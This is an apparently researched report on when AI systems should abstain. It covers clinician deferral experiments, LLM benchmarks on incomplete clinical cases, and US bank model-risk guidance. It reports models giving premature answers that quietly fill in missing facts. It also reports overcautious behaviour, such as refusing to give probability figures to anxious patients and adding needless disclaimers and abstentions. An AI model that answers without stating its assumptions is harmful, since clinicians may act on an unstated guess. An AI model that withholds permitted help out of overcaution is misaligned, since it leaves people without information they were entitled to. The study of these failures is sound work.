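In an exploratory analysis, self-rated experts also gave more correct final answers when the software sometimes abstained. But all the advice was sound, so accepting more of it could not make a decision worse. With a fallible model, underwriters might also become more receptive to its mistakes. Because the software abstained at random, the experiment does not show whether people decide well on the cases where a real system would abstain.

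None of these three experiments compared two wordings of the same abstention. Bondi and colleagues varied which facts people saw. Jabbour and colleagues used only one phrase, as did Wolczynski and colleagues. An obvious message to test is "No prediction for pneumonia. This does not mean that pneumonia is unlikely." Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training as another remedy, but the short lesson and compulsory question in their own experiment were not enough.

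### When most deferred cases have the same answer

Even a well-worded message leaves clinicians with an unusual selection of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.21% showed the rarer condition. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with that condition. Clinicians would therefore see it far more often among deferred cases than in their ordinary work.

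To find out whether this matters, the researchers had 226 people sort 150 deferred galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, 62% when 90% of the images were smooth, and 79% when 10% were smooth. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those were more common.

Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who distrust an exam in which the correct answer is "B" six times in a row. After a long run of identical answers, participants were more likely to switch to a wrong one. If radiologists reacted the same way, a deferral system that sent them mostly images with disease would lead them to dismiss some of it. But the participants were amateurs who received no feedback, and radiologists may not expect an even split. The researchers propose telling users that deferred cases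 may be unevenly distributed, but have not yet tested this.

### Showing the possible answers instead of hiding them

When no single answer is certain enough, software can also show a prediction set, a list of the answers that it cannot rule out. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. For a patient with one undiagnosed illness, the screen might show "pneumonia or heart failure" instead of "the model defers to you". A clinician would be less likely to assume that pneumonia had been ruled out if it were on the list.

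The value of a list of possible answers depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers. An expert verifier recognises the correct answer whenever the list contains it, and a random guesser picks blindly from the list. Suppose one system gives three answers per case and includes the correct one 96% of the time, while another gives a single answer that is correct 75% of the time. With the first system, the expert is right in 96% of cases and the guesser in 32%. With the second, both are right in 75%. Real clinicians presumably fall between the two, and may be close to the expert on common diseases and to the guesser on rare ones.

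Simulated readers do not tire, panic or misread a message. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how people use prediction sets, and warns against generalizing from any single experiment about which method or what share of correct lists serves people best. Acute respiratory failure would be a hard test, because its causes can occur together. A clinician who reads "pneumonia or heart failure" might treat one and forget that the patient could have both.

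## Language models asked clinical questions with information missing

Software that scores loans or X-rays has a fixed list of inputs, so a programmer can make it stop when one is empty. A language model has no such list; a physician types in whatever she knows about a patient and asks a question. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and a clinical question is likely to be followed by a clinical answer, whether or not the description contains the facts the answer depends on. The reply reads just as fluently when the model has filled a gap with a guess.

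Suppose a user tells a language model that a 65-year-old man has palpitations and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and asks whether his stroke risk is high. The answer depends on whether he has diabetes, high blood pressure or heart failure, or has had a stroke before, and the user has mentioned none of these. A model that replies "low risk" has in effect assumed that none of the four applies.

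A system should not abstain whenever information is missing, because medical records are rarely complete and some missing facts would not change the decision. If a patient has already had a stroke, his risk is high whatever his blood sugar, and waiting for a blood test delays his treatment needlessly.

### When the missing fact does not matter

Many clinical decisions use a score that adds up points for particular findings and recommends treatment at or above a certain total. In an invented example, the treatment threshold is 3 and the notes leave out one item, diabetes, which adds 1 point if the patient has it.

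| Known total | Possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Do not treat |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Cannot decide |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | Treat |

The patients with known totals of 1 and 3 are determinable cases, because the known facts settle the decision whatever the missing one turns out to be. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, give the general rule. Let S_min be the total if every missing item takes its lowest value, S_max the total if every missing item takes its highest, and T the threshold:

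treat if S_min ≥ T; do not treat if S_max < T; otherwise cannot decide

The answer "do not treat" for the patient with 2 points depends on an unstated assumption that he has no diabetes. Calculating his total with and without diabetes exposes the assumption, because the two totals lead to different decisions. The output can then read, "Treat if the patient has diabetes, otherwise do not; the notes do not mention it." This gives the physician an explicit assumption to check, perhaps with one question if the patient is in the room. For the patient with 3 points, the answer needs no assumption about diabetes.

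The same reasoning works for a loan. If a lender limits the debt-to-income ratio to 43%, an applicant who earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,300 on known debts is over the limit at 46%. A missing statement for another debt could only raise the ratio, so the application is over the limit either way. If the known payments were $2,000, or 40%, the missing statement could put the ratio over the limit. If a payslip from a second job were missing, the first case could no longer be decided, because the extra income might bring the ratio under the limit. Whether a case can be decided therefore depends on what might be missing, and someone has to list those items.

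### Eight models and 188 cases

Watanabe and colleagues built their test from 16 scores that appear in clinical guidelines for conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and sepsis. CHADS2, the score for stroke risk, gives 2 points for a previous stroke or brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older each add 1 point, and a total of 2 means high risk.

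A physician wrote or checked 188 short case descriptions. Of these, 64 were complete, 60 lacked items but still had enough information to determine the answer, and 64 lacked items that could change it. For each case, the models had to choose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". The researchers first asked each model to explain every score. In the main analysis, they counted only the scores the model had explained correctly, to avoid mistaking ignorance of a score for bad reasoning.

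Every model answered at least 95% of the complete cases correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers on incomplete cases, first with a plain question and then with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Determinable, plain question | Undeterminable, plain question | Determinable, worked examples | Undeterminable, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 9% | 94% | 96% |
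| o3-pro | 97% | 39% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 58% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 53% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 60% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 64% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 41% | 89% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 52% | 98% | 90% |

With the plain question, every model did worse on undeterminable cases, which nobody could have decided from the description, than on determinable ones. Errors on undeterminable cases were premature answers, while most errors on determinable cases were needless abstentions. GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to 91% of the undeterminable cases and failed on 10% of the determinable ones. The older GPT-4o gave a definite answer to only 42% of the undeterminable cases but failed on 29% of the determinable ones.

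The physician classified 245 errors that models made when told to reason step by step. In 186 (76%), the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing item, typically by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. In another 41 (17%), the missing item had led the model to abstain although the known facts sufficed, or to choose the more severe category as a precaution. This classification relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they arrived at their answers. But the models' accuracy supports it, since they did worse on undeterminable cases when there were more items to track. They were right on 32% of these cases for scores with more than five items and on 59% for shorter ones.

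Models were about as likely to apply a score correctly whether or not they had explained it correctly. When Watanabe and colleagues included all the cases, the models were right 79% of the time when they had explained the score correctly and 77% of the time when they had not. A physician who asks an assistant to explain a score will therefore learn little about how it handles an incomplete record.

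### Worked examples did more than warnings

To reduce premature answers, the researchers used a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a warning that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes. The prompt also told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. Across the eight models, average accuracy rose from 47% to 55% on undeterminable cases and fell from 87% to 86% on determinable ones. Asking each model to check its own answers in a separate session did not help with the undeterminable cases.

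Another prompt explained the rule with S_min and S_max and applied it to three example patients, using a score not in the test. This raised average accuracy to 94% on undeterminable cases and 93% on determinable ones. However, accuracy on complete cases fell from about 98% to 96%, and o3-pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 became slightly less accurate on determinable cases.

Watanabe and colleagues write that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstentions, but their evidence for this is weak. Across models and zero-shot prompts (those without worked examples), the two kinds of accuracy were negatively correlated, but not significantly (p = 0.097). The correlation had been significant in an earlier version of the study with half as many cases (p = 0.027). Adding worked examples also improved both averages.

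They consider worked examples impractical because patients lack the medical knowledge to write them and because the examples would not help with other kinds of decision. The lack of medical knowledge is a problem for a patient using a chatbot, but much less so for a hospital, whose supplier can write the instructions once for everybody. Examples from a single score did help with sixteen others, though all of these add up points and compare the total with a threshold. A supplier could also have the model mark each item as present, absent or not mentioned, and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program. The model would still have to avoid marking an unmentioned item as absent, which was its most common mistake.

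### When a plausible assumption is good enough

The rule gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Suppose one in a thousand patients like the man with 2 points has the missing condition. Under Chow's rule, which weighs the chance of an error against the drawbacks of abstaining, a system should then usually answer "do not treat". If half of such patients have the condition, the system should first find out whether this patient does. Watanabe and colleagues mark "Not met" as wrong in both cases. That is fair when the question is whether the patient meets a criterion, but a premature answer in their test would not always be a bad decision on a ward.

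Physicians also leave many normal findings out of their notes, so when a note doesn't mention a problem, that is sometimes good evidence that the patient doesn't have it. The researchers did not test physicians, arguing that a perfect score is possible in a task with fixed rules. It is therefore unknown how often a busy doctor would answer prematurely on the same cases.

Treating missing evidence as a "no" is most dangerous when the question is whether something is safe. For example, a model that has seen no reports of a drug damaging the liver would be wrong to conclude from this alone that the risk is low. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on whether 47 drugs can damage the liver. They chose this subject because the evidence is scattered over drug labels, case reports and laboratory studies, and because unfounded reassurance can have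 serious consequences.

### Offering an option to abstain

Most tests of medical abstention adapt multiple-choice exams. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam and the study platform AMBOSS. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete the most informative clue from each question, and presented the original and edited versions both with and without an "abstain" option. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, along with OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1.

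Adding the option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the clue did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved abstention only a little. Switching on a "thinking" mode made the Qwen models abstain slightly less often. There were exceptions to the option's effect, including GPT-4.1, which in some settings became both more accurate and more uncertain when it could abstain.

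The multiple-choice format explains part of this result. Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by the length of the prediction set, which is the list of answers the model cannot rule out. Adding an option to a question leaves room for a longer list. A model that must pick a letter also cannot abstain unless one of the letters means abstaining. This still matters when designing a form, because software given only the choices "treat" and "do not treat" will return one of them.

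Models given the option to abstain often failed to use it when they should have. Human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain or ask for more information on 38 of 49 edited questions. Qwen models abstained on 5 of these 38, and on 2 of the 11 that a clinician could have answered. Their choice to answer or abstain therefore matched the annotators' judgment on only 14 of the 49 questions. A program that always abstained would have matched on 38, so a test also needs questions that can be answered. The instructions may have discouraged abstention, because they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort.

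Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, varied the wording of the option. They tested 17 models on licensing-exam questions, on entrance-exam questions from India and on difficult real cases published in a medical journal. The researchers removed the correct answer and put an abstention in its place. On the journal cases, with three wrong answers to choose from, the wording made a large difference to GPT-5.2:

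| Wording of the abstention | Share of cases in which GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | just over 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in about 30% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. Several open models, including Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, chose it less than 25% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people find helpful, but they did not test this explanation.

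CLEAR removes the correct answer from the options but keeps the patient's details, so it does not test how models handle missing facts. A model that has identified the diagnosis but cannot find it among the options should choose "None of the Above", because "I don't know" would be untrue. Some of the drop from 50% to 25% may therefore reflect a correct reading of the wording. Choosing a wrong diagnosis instead is harder to justify.

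When both options were available, models across the three sets of questions chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. Guo and colleagues note that merely adding "I don't know" can increase wrong answers. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose 3 points on the journal cases but fell 2 on the licensing exam. With step-by-step reasoning, they fell 6 points on the journal cases and rose 7 on the exam. OpenAI's models answered only 400 questions from each set, so shifts of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The larger shifts suggest that a hospital should test its exact prompt wording on its own kind of cases before relying on it.

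They also report that the gap between accuracy and abstention, which they call the humility deficit, widens as models grow. This gap can widen simply because accuracy rises. GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o on the journal cases, so the larger gap does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 is more likely to answer when it should abstain.

### Other tests and signals of doubt

These results are already dated. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the newest model tested in either ClinDet-Bench or CLEAR, in December 2025, and the main developers have since released stronger models. It is unclear whether these give fewer premature answers. In ClinDet-Bench, greater general ability did not reliably reduce premature answers, as the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o shows.

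*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026), from the same July conference as ClinDet-Bench, supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed the correct answers from a test and added an "I abstain" option. The instructions presented the choice as critical to safety, with consequences for patients. Models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answer options. No plausible assumption about a missing item can justify an answer when the question is hidden, so the result is hard to explain as sensible guessing.

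Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that several leading models changed neither how often they abstained nor the confidence they expressed. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a penalty written into a prompt to set the threshold for abstaining in the way that Chow's rule requires, which fits the modest effect of the prison warning. A separate program could read the model's confidence and apply the threshold, provided that the confidence is well calibrated.

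Such a program could also ask the model the same question several times and abstain if the answers differ. This will miss the typical ClinDet-Bench error, because a model that treats unmentioned diabetes as absent may do so every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026) notes that existing methods based on consistency or confidence use a single round of answers, and proposes examining how models reach a consensus over several rounds of discussion. However, if every model starts from the same unstated assumption, the discussion may not reveal the error.

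### Doubt, danger and needless caution

*When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, distinguishes two kinds of abstention. In uncertainty-driven abstention, the model withholds an answer because its confidence is low. In safety-driven abstention, it declines because the information could cause harm. If a parent asks for a child's dose of a painkiller without giving the child's weight, the model should abstain because of uncertainty, and it can answer once it has the weight. A request for ways to obtain strong painkillers without a prescription should be declined for safety, regardless of any further detail about the person's health.

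Researchers can test whether a model abstains because of uncertainty by deleting and restoring facts, but to test whether it abstains for safety, they have to vary the possible harm while keeping the facts the same. The review finds that few benchmarks cover realistic medical situations of either kind, and it proposes an evaluation framework with a first trial implementation. It also reports that most existing abstention mechanisms use a separate tool to decide when the model should abstain.

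A single abstention rate can hide the difference between abstentions caused by missing information and those caused by caution. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* examined how models explain words for risk, such as when a patient asks what "likely" means as a number. Models often declined to give a figure, although earlier research found that patients prefer one. They declined more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. Neither changes what the word means, so missing information cannot explain the extra abstentions.

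*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models give more warnings and advice to see a doctor when questions are more urgent. The researchers consider a general disclaimer or referral a minimum standard, but warn that cautious referrals could lead people to use health services unnecessarily. If every answer carries a disclaimer, readers can't use it to identify the doubtful ones. Advice to see a doctor is more useful when it gives the reason, such as a missing blood pressure reading that would change the recommendation.

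Calls for medical models to abstain more should therefore specify in which cases. An extra abstention can prevent a wrong treatment if the case is undeterminable, but can only add a test or a delay if it is determinable. If a model is given 800 determinable cases and 200 undeterminable ones, a prompt that makes it abstain on an additional 10% of each group prevents 20 premature answers and causes 80 needless abstentions. This is worthwhile only if a premature answer does more than four times as much harm as a needless abstention. The balance improves if the model can ask a short question instead of abstaining, but ClinDet-Bench did not include that option.

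### Insurance payments and real clinics

Insurers face the same two errors when they decide whether to pay for a treatment. A premature refusal can keep a patient from a drug she is entitled to, and a premature approval costs the insurer money. Needlessly calling a case undeterminable may delay the drug while someone looks for a document that could not change the result. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested models on such decisions, with "undeterminable" as one possible outcome. According to the study, earlier tests of whether models can follow treatment guidelines always supplied enough information for a definite answer.

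Lenders could build a test of this kind by taking complete applications with known outcomes, deleting one item at a time, and working out from their own rules whether the remaining information still determines the decision. This would work for a fixed limit, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio. It would be much harder for a judgement about whether illness excuses a missed payment, because no formula gives the highest and lowest possible result.

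*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested an assistant in patient care through a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups rather than individual patients to receive the assistant or not. The assistant raised a red alert when it classified something in the documented information as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to these alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

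The trial found no evidence that the assistant changed prescribing. The adjusted odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), so the odds could have fallen or risen by about half. Advice that experts consider safe may not change what happens to patients, particularly when clinicians adopt only part of it.

The safety ratings cover alerts that the assistant raised. They do not measure abstention or how often the assistant should first have asked for a missing fact. For example, a clinician may have examined a child's ears without recording it, and an assistant that reads only the record could wrongly conclude that the clinician skipped the examination. To measure abstention, the experts would have to judge whether each record contained enough information to support a conclusion, then compare that judgement with whether the assistant answered, asked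 a question or abstained.

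## US bank guidance on documenting a model's assumptions and limits

A language model that treats unmentioned diabetes as absent relies on an unwritten assumption. Ordinary credit models also rest on assumptions, and since 2011 US bank supervisors have advised banks to identify and test them. The supervisors are concerned about model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used outside its limits. A model may be wrong because its developers used poor data or a poor method. A sound model can also cause losses, for example if a bank uses a model of mortgage defaults to price loans to restaurants.

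### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. It is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, a bank's documentation was supposed to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its assumptions and limits were.

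The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve attached the new guidance to letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), and withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

The new text defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The definition in SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences without the word "financial". If a bank wrongly refuses a sound borrower, the borrower may lose a house, but only the bank's lost profit on the loan clearly counts as model risk under the new definition.

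### What force the guidance has

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or with activities outside ordinary community banking.

Even for the largest banks, the guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance on documenting assumptions. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They could do so, for example, if an untested model led a bank into reckless lending.

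### Which models the guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. A fixed rule that withholds a default-risk score when a payslip is missing is therefore probably not a model, so the part of a lending system that determines when to abstain may fall outside the guidance even though the score itself is covered.

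The attention a model deserves depends partly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally treat a model that helps to meet regulatory requirements as riskier than one that does not. Materiality is separate from the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

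This directs scarce experts to the models that could hurt the bank most. But a model that handles 1% of a bank's lending may be immaterial to the bank and still determine the outcome for everyone it scores.

### Documenting assumptions and testing them

According to the guidance, development generally begins with "a clear statement of purpose", which later guides the choice of data and tests. Validation then evaluates whether the model performs as expected, and it has three components:

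- Conceptual soundness covers the design. Validators assess and document the main modelling choices, including assumptions, qualitative judgements and the selection of data. If the theory is hard to evaluate, they may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened, such as predicted and actual defaults.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and market conditions change.

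Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

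The guidance's paragraph on documentation has only two sentences. It mentions continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and help with repairing models, but not assumptions or limits. Under validation, the guidance states that banks should document assumptions. It repeatedly mentions identifying, understanding and communicating limitations, but does not explain how to record them. The guidance does not ask for a record of individual decisions, so a bank could keep excellent records about its model and still be unable to reconstruct why it refused a particular applicant.

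### Overrides drop out of the text

An override is a person's decision to set aside the model's result in one case. SR 11-7 told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and to track how those cases turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently did better than the model, were a sign that the model needed revision.

SR 26-2 never uses the word "override". It mentions overlays and adjustments, which change a model's output, often for a whole group of cases. For example, a bank applies an overlay when it adds two percentage points to every default estimate in a town where a factory has closed. An underwriter who approves one laid-off applicant because she has already signed a contract for a new job is making an override.

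Banks can still usefully analyse overrides as part of outcomes analysis. Suppose underwriters override the model to approve 500 applicants with a predicted default rate of 10%. If only 4% default, the underwriters probably have information that is missing from the model. If 10% default, they have not picked out the better risks. This method does not work for applicants whom the model accepted but underwriters refused, because those applicants leave no repayment record.

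### Models from outside suppliers

Many banks buy models and may not receive the code, data or method, because these belong to the vendor. The agencies say the same principles apply to these models. Either the bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should understand its design and development data and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. The closing passage of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to SR 26-2, says a bank that has a product customised should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

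Outcomes analysis is the most useful of these checks when the vendor keeps its method secret, because the bank needs only the scores and the repayment records. It is of little use until the first loans have had time to default, so before then the bank depends on what the vendor discloses about the borrowers in the development data.

The agencies are also revising their separate guidance on suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies believe banks applied the 2023 version too broadly and often read it as prescriptive. Failing to comply with the new version would not trigger supervisory action either.

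### An applicant with irregular income

In an invented example, a bank uses data on loans to salaried borrowers to build a model that predicts default. One input is the applicant's average income over the last three months, which is a fair guide to income in the coming years for most salaried people.

A wedding photographer applies for a loan in September. She earned $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000 in the three summer months, an average of $8,000. Over the whole year she earned $54,000, or $4,500 a month, and in January she earned $1,500. Her debt payments would be $2,000 a month. The model uses the summer average, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 25%, but her ratio over the whole year is 44%.

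Entering the yearly figure instead would not fully solve the problem, because the developers estimated the link between debt ratios and default from data on people who are paid every month. A borrower who earns most of her money in summer might run out of cash in February at a ratio that a salaried borrower could manage.

| Step | What the bank does | What SR 26-2 says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Writes down that the last three months' income is a fair guide to income over the life of the loan | Validators should assess and document assumptions |
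| Test | Compares the lowest month of the past year with the yearly average; below half, the assumption fails | Monitoring should consider changes in clients and the relevance of data, but there is no specific test |
| Limit on use | Withholds the score if the assumption fails | Use beyond the intended purpose "introduces additional uncertainty and risk" |
| Route to a person | Sends the case to an underwriter, who asks for two years of tax returns and records the decision with reasons | No such route, though users may supplement the output with other information |

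The photographer's January income is below $2,250, which is half her monthly average, so the software withholds the score. The message to the underwriter could read, "Cannot decide: income varies too much for this model. This is not a sign of high risk." This means the same as Desktop Underwriter's "Out of Scope" and shows the underwriter what to look for. The tax returns contain facts the model did not have. If the bank then refuses the loan, other laws govern the reasons it must give her.

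The bank can use past loans to see whether it needs the limit. Suppose it has made 10,000 loans using the model, which predicted a 4% default rate for both salaried borrowers and those with irregular incomes.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 9,600 | 384 | 384 |
| Irregular income | 400 | 16 | 36 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 420 |

Across all loans, the default rate is 4.2% instead of the predicted 4.0%, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Among the 400 borrowers with irregular incomes, defaults are more than double the prediction. Chance would typically move the number of defaults in this group by about 4 in either direction, so an excess of 20 is strong evidence that the assumption fails for them. A validator who checked only the total would pass the model. The guidance does not mention breaking outcomes down by type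 of borrower, although its advice to consider changes in clients suggests doing so.

If the bank's model for setting credit card limits uses the same three-month average, the error may lead the bank to lend the photographer too much twice. The agencies advise banks to assess such shared assumptions together as part of aggregate risk.

The bank could eventually extend the model to people with irregular incomes, but the guidance suggests further analysis first. With only 36 defaults to learn from, the bank would do better to keep referring these applicants for now.

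### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI models, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies say they excluded both because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave the choice of controls to each bank's risk management.

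A practical argument for the exclusion is that detailed advice in April might have committed banks to unsuitable tests. The validation in SR 26-2 suits a model that gives the same output for the same input until somebody changes it. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier can update it without the bank's involvement. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC has since recognised that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems.

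Critics reply that banks are already using the technology. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

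The exclusion doesn't affect the photographer's bank if its default model is an ordinary statistical one, but it matters if the bank adds a language model to estimate her income from her bank statements. The guidance would still cover the default model, but not the language model that supplies one of its most important inputs. Validators could check the income estimates as input data, which the guidance covers, but it includes no advice on testing the language model. Rapid change in the technology is a good reason to keep guidance short and revise it often, but a weaker reason to have none.

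On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners on AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The OCC describes the framework as a "living document". It covers uses such as credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations.

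The OCC's framework is more specific about limits than SR 26-2. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (Mayer Brown, 2026) quotes its suggestion that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". Under the framework, banks may also separate what a system can do alone from what calls for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". SR 26-2, the April text on conventional credit models, does not mention abstention.

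According to National Law Review's summary of the framework, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action. A high volume of approvals may make this oversight ineffective, for example when an underwriter has forty files to clear by evening. The article also advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including approvals and overrides.

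### The request for information

In April the three agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has made a separate request for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology.

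Examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources in a June 2026 Reuters report, published by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. By October, the questions included whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank may therefore be asked about a system on which the interagency guidance gives no advice.

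### The FSB and the UK's SS1/23

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published twelve non-binding practices for adopting AI. They cover AI agents, which SR 26-2 does not. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms should document their use of AI and assess the materiality and risk of each application, at the outset and during operation. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which summarises the June draft, also lists inventories, approvals and documentation throughout a system's life.

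The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The photographer's bank has such a trigger, which sends the case to an underwriter if the past year includes a low month.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, is more precise than the US guidance about what banks should document. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Their model inventory should list each model's assumptions, its limitations and the operating boundaries within which they expect it to perform acceptably. The documentation should allow an independent expert to understand the model and reproduce its results. SS1/23 also covers restrictions on a model's use and adjustments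 to its output. Complex rule-based methods that strongly affect business decisions may deserve similar treatment even if they don't count as models, so a British bank would have more reason than an American one to validate the rule that withholds a score. SS1/23 is not binding, but it sets out what the supervisor expects, whereas the US agencies have said they will not criticize banks for failing to comply with their guidance.

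### Whether documentation reduces errors

The US agencies base SR 26-2 on supervisory experience and industry feedback. They offer no evidence that good documentation reduces errors, and cite no study comparing the errors of banks with good and poor documentation. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found gaps in documentation at some firms without formal processes for testing and approving AI. That finding links weak processes to weak records, but does not show that either led to worse decisions.

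A written limit may not be enough by itself. In the experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians missed treatments even when they knew what the deferral message meant. An underwriter could likewise read that a model is meant for salaried borrowers and still trust its score for a photographer. Documentation seems more likely to help if a developer turns it into a check that runs on every application, as in the example, because then nobody has to remember the limit.

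A bank could test this at modest cost by randomly splitting underwriters into three groups. The first would get a page listing the model's assumptions, the second would get an automatic warning when an application breaches one, and the third would get neither. Every group would assess the same invented applications, some of which breach an assumption. The bank could then count how many breaches each group caught and how many sound applications each group needlessly held up.

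## US rules and clinicians' requests on checking the basis of a recommendation

A hospital that buys a prediction model, like a bank that buys a credit model, learns about its assumptions and limits largely from the vendor. Under US law, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. This rule relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes.

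### The Epic sepsis model

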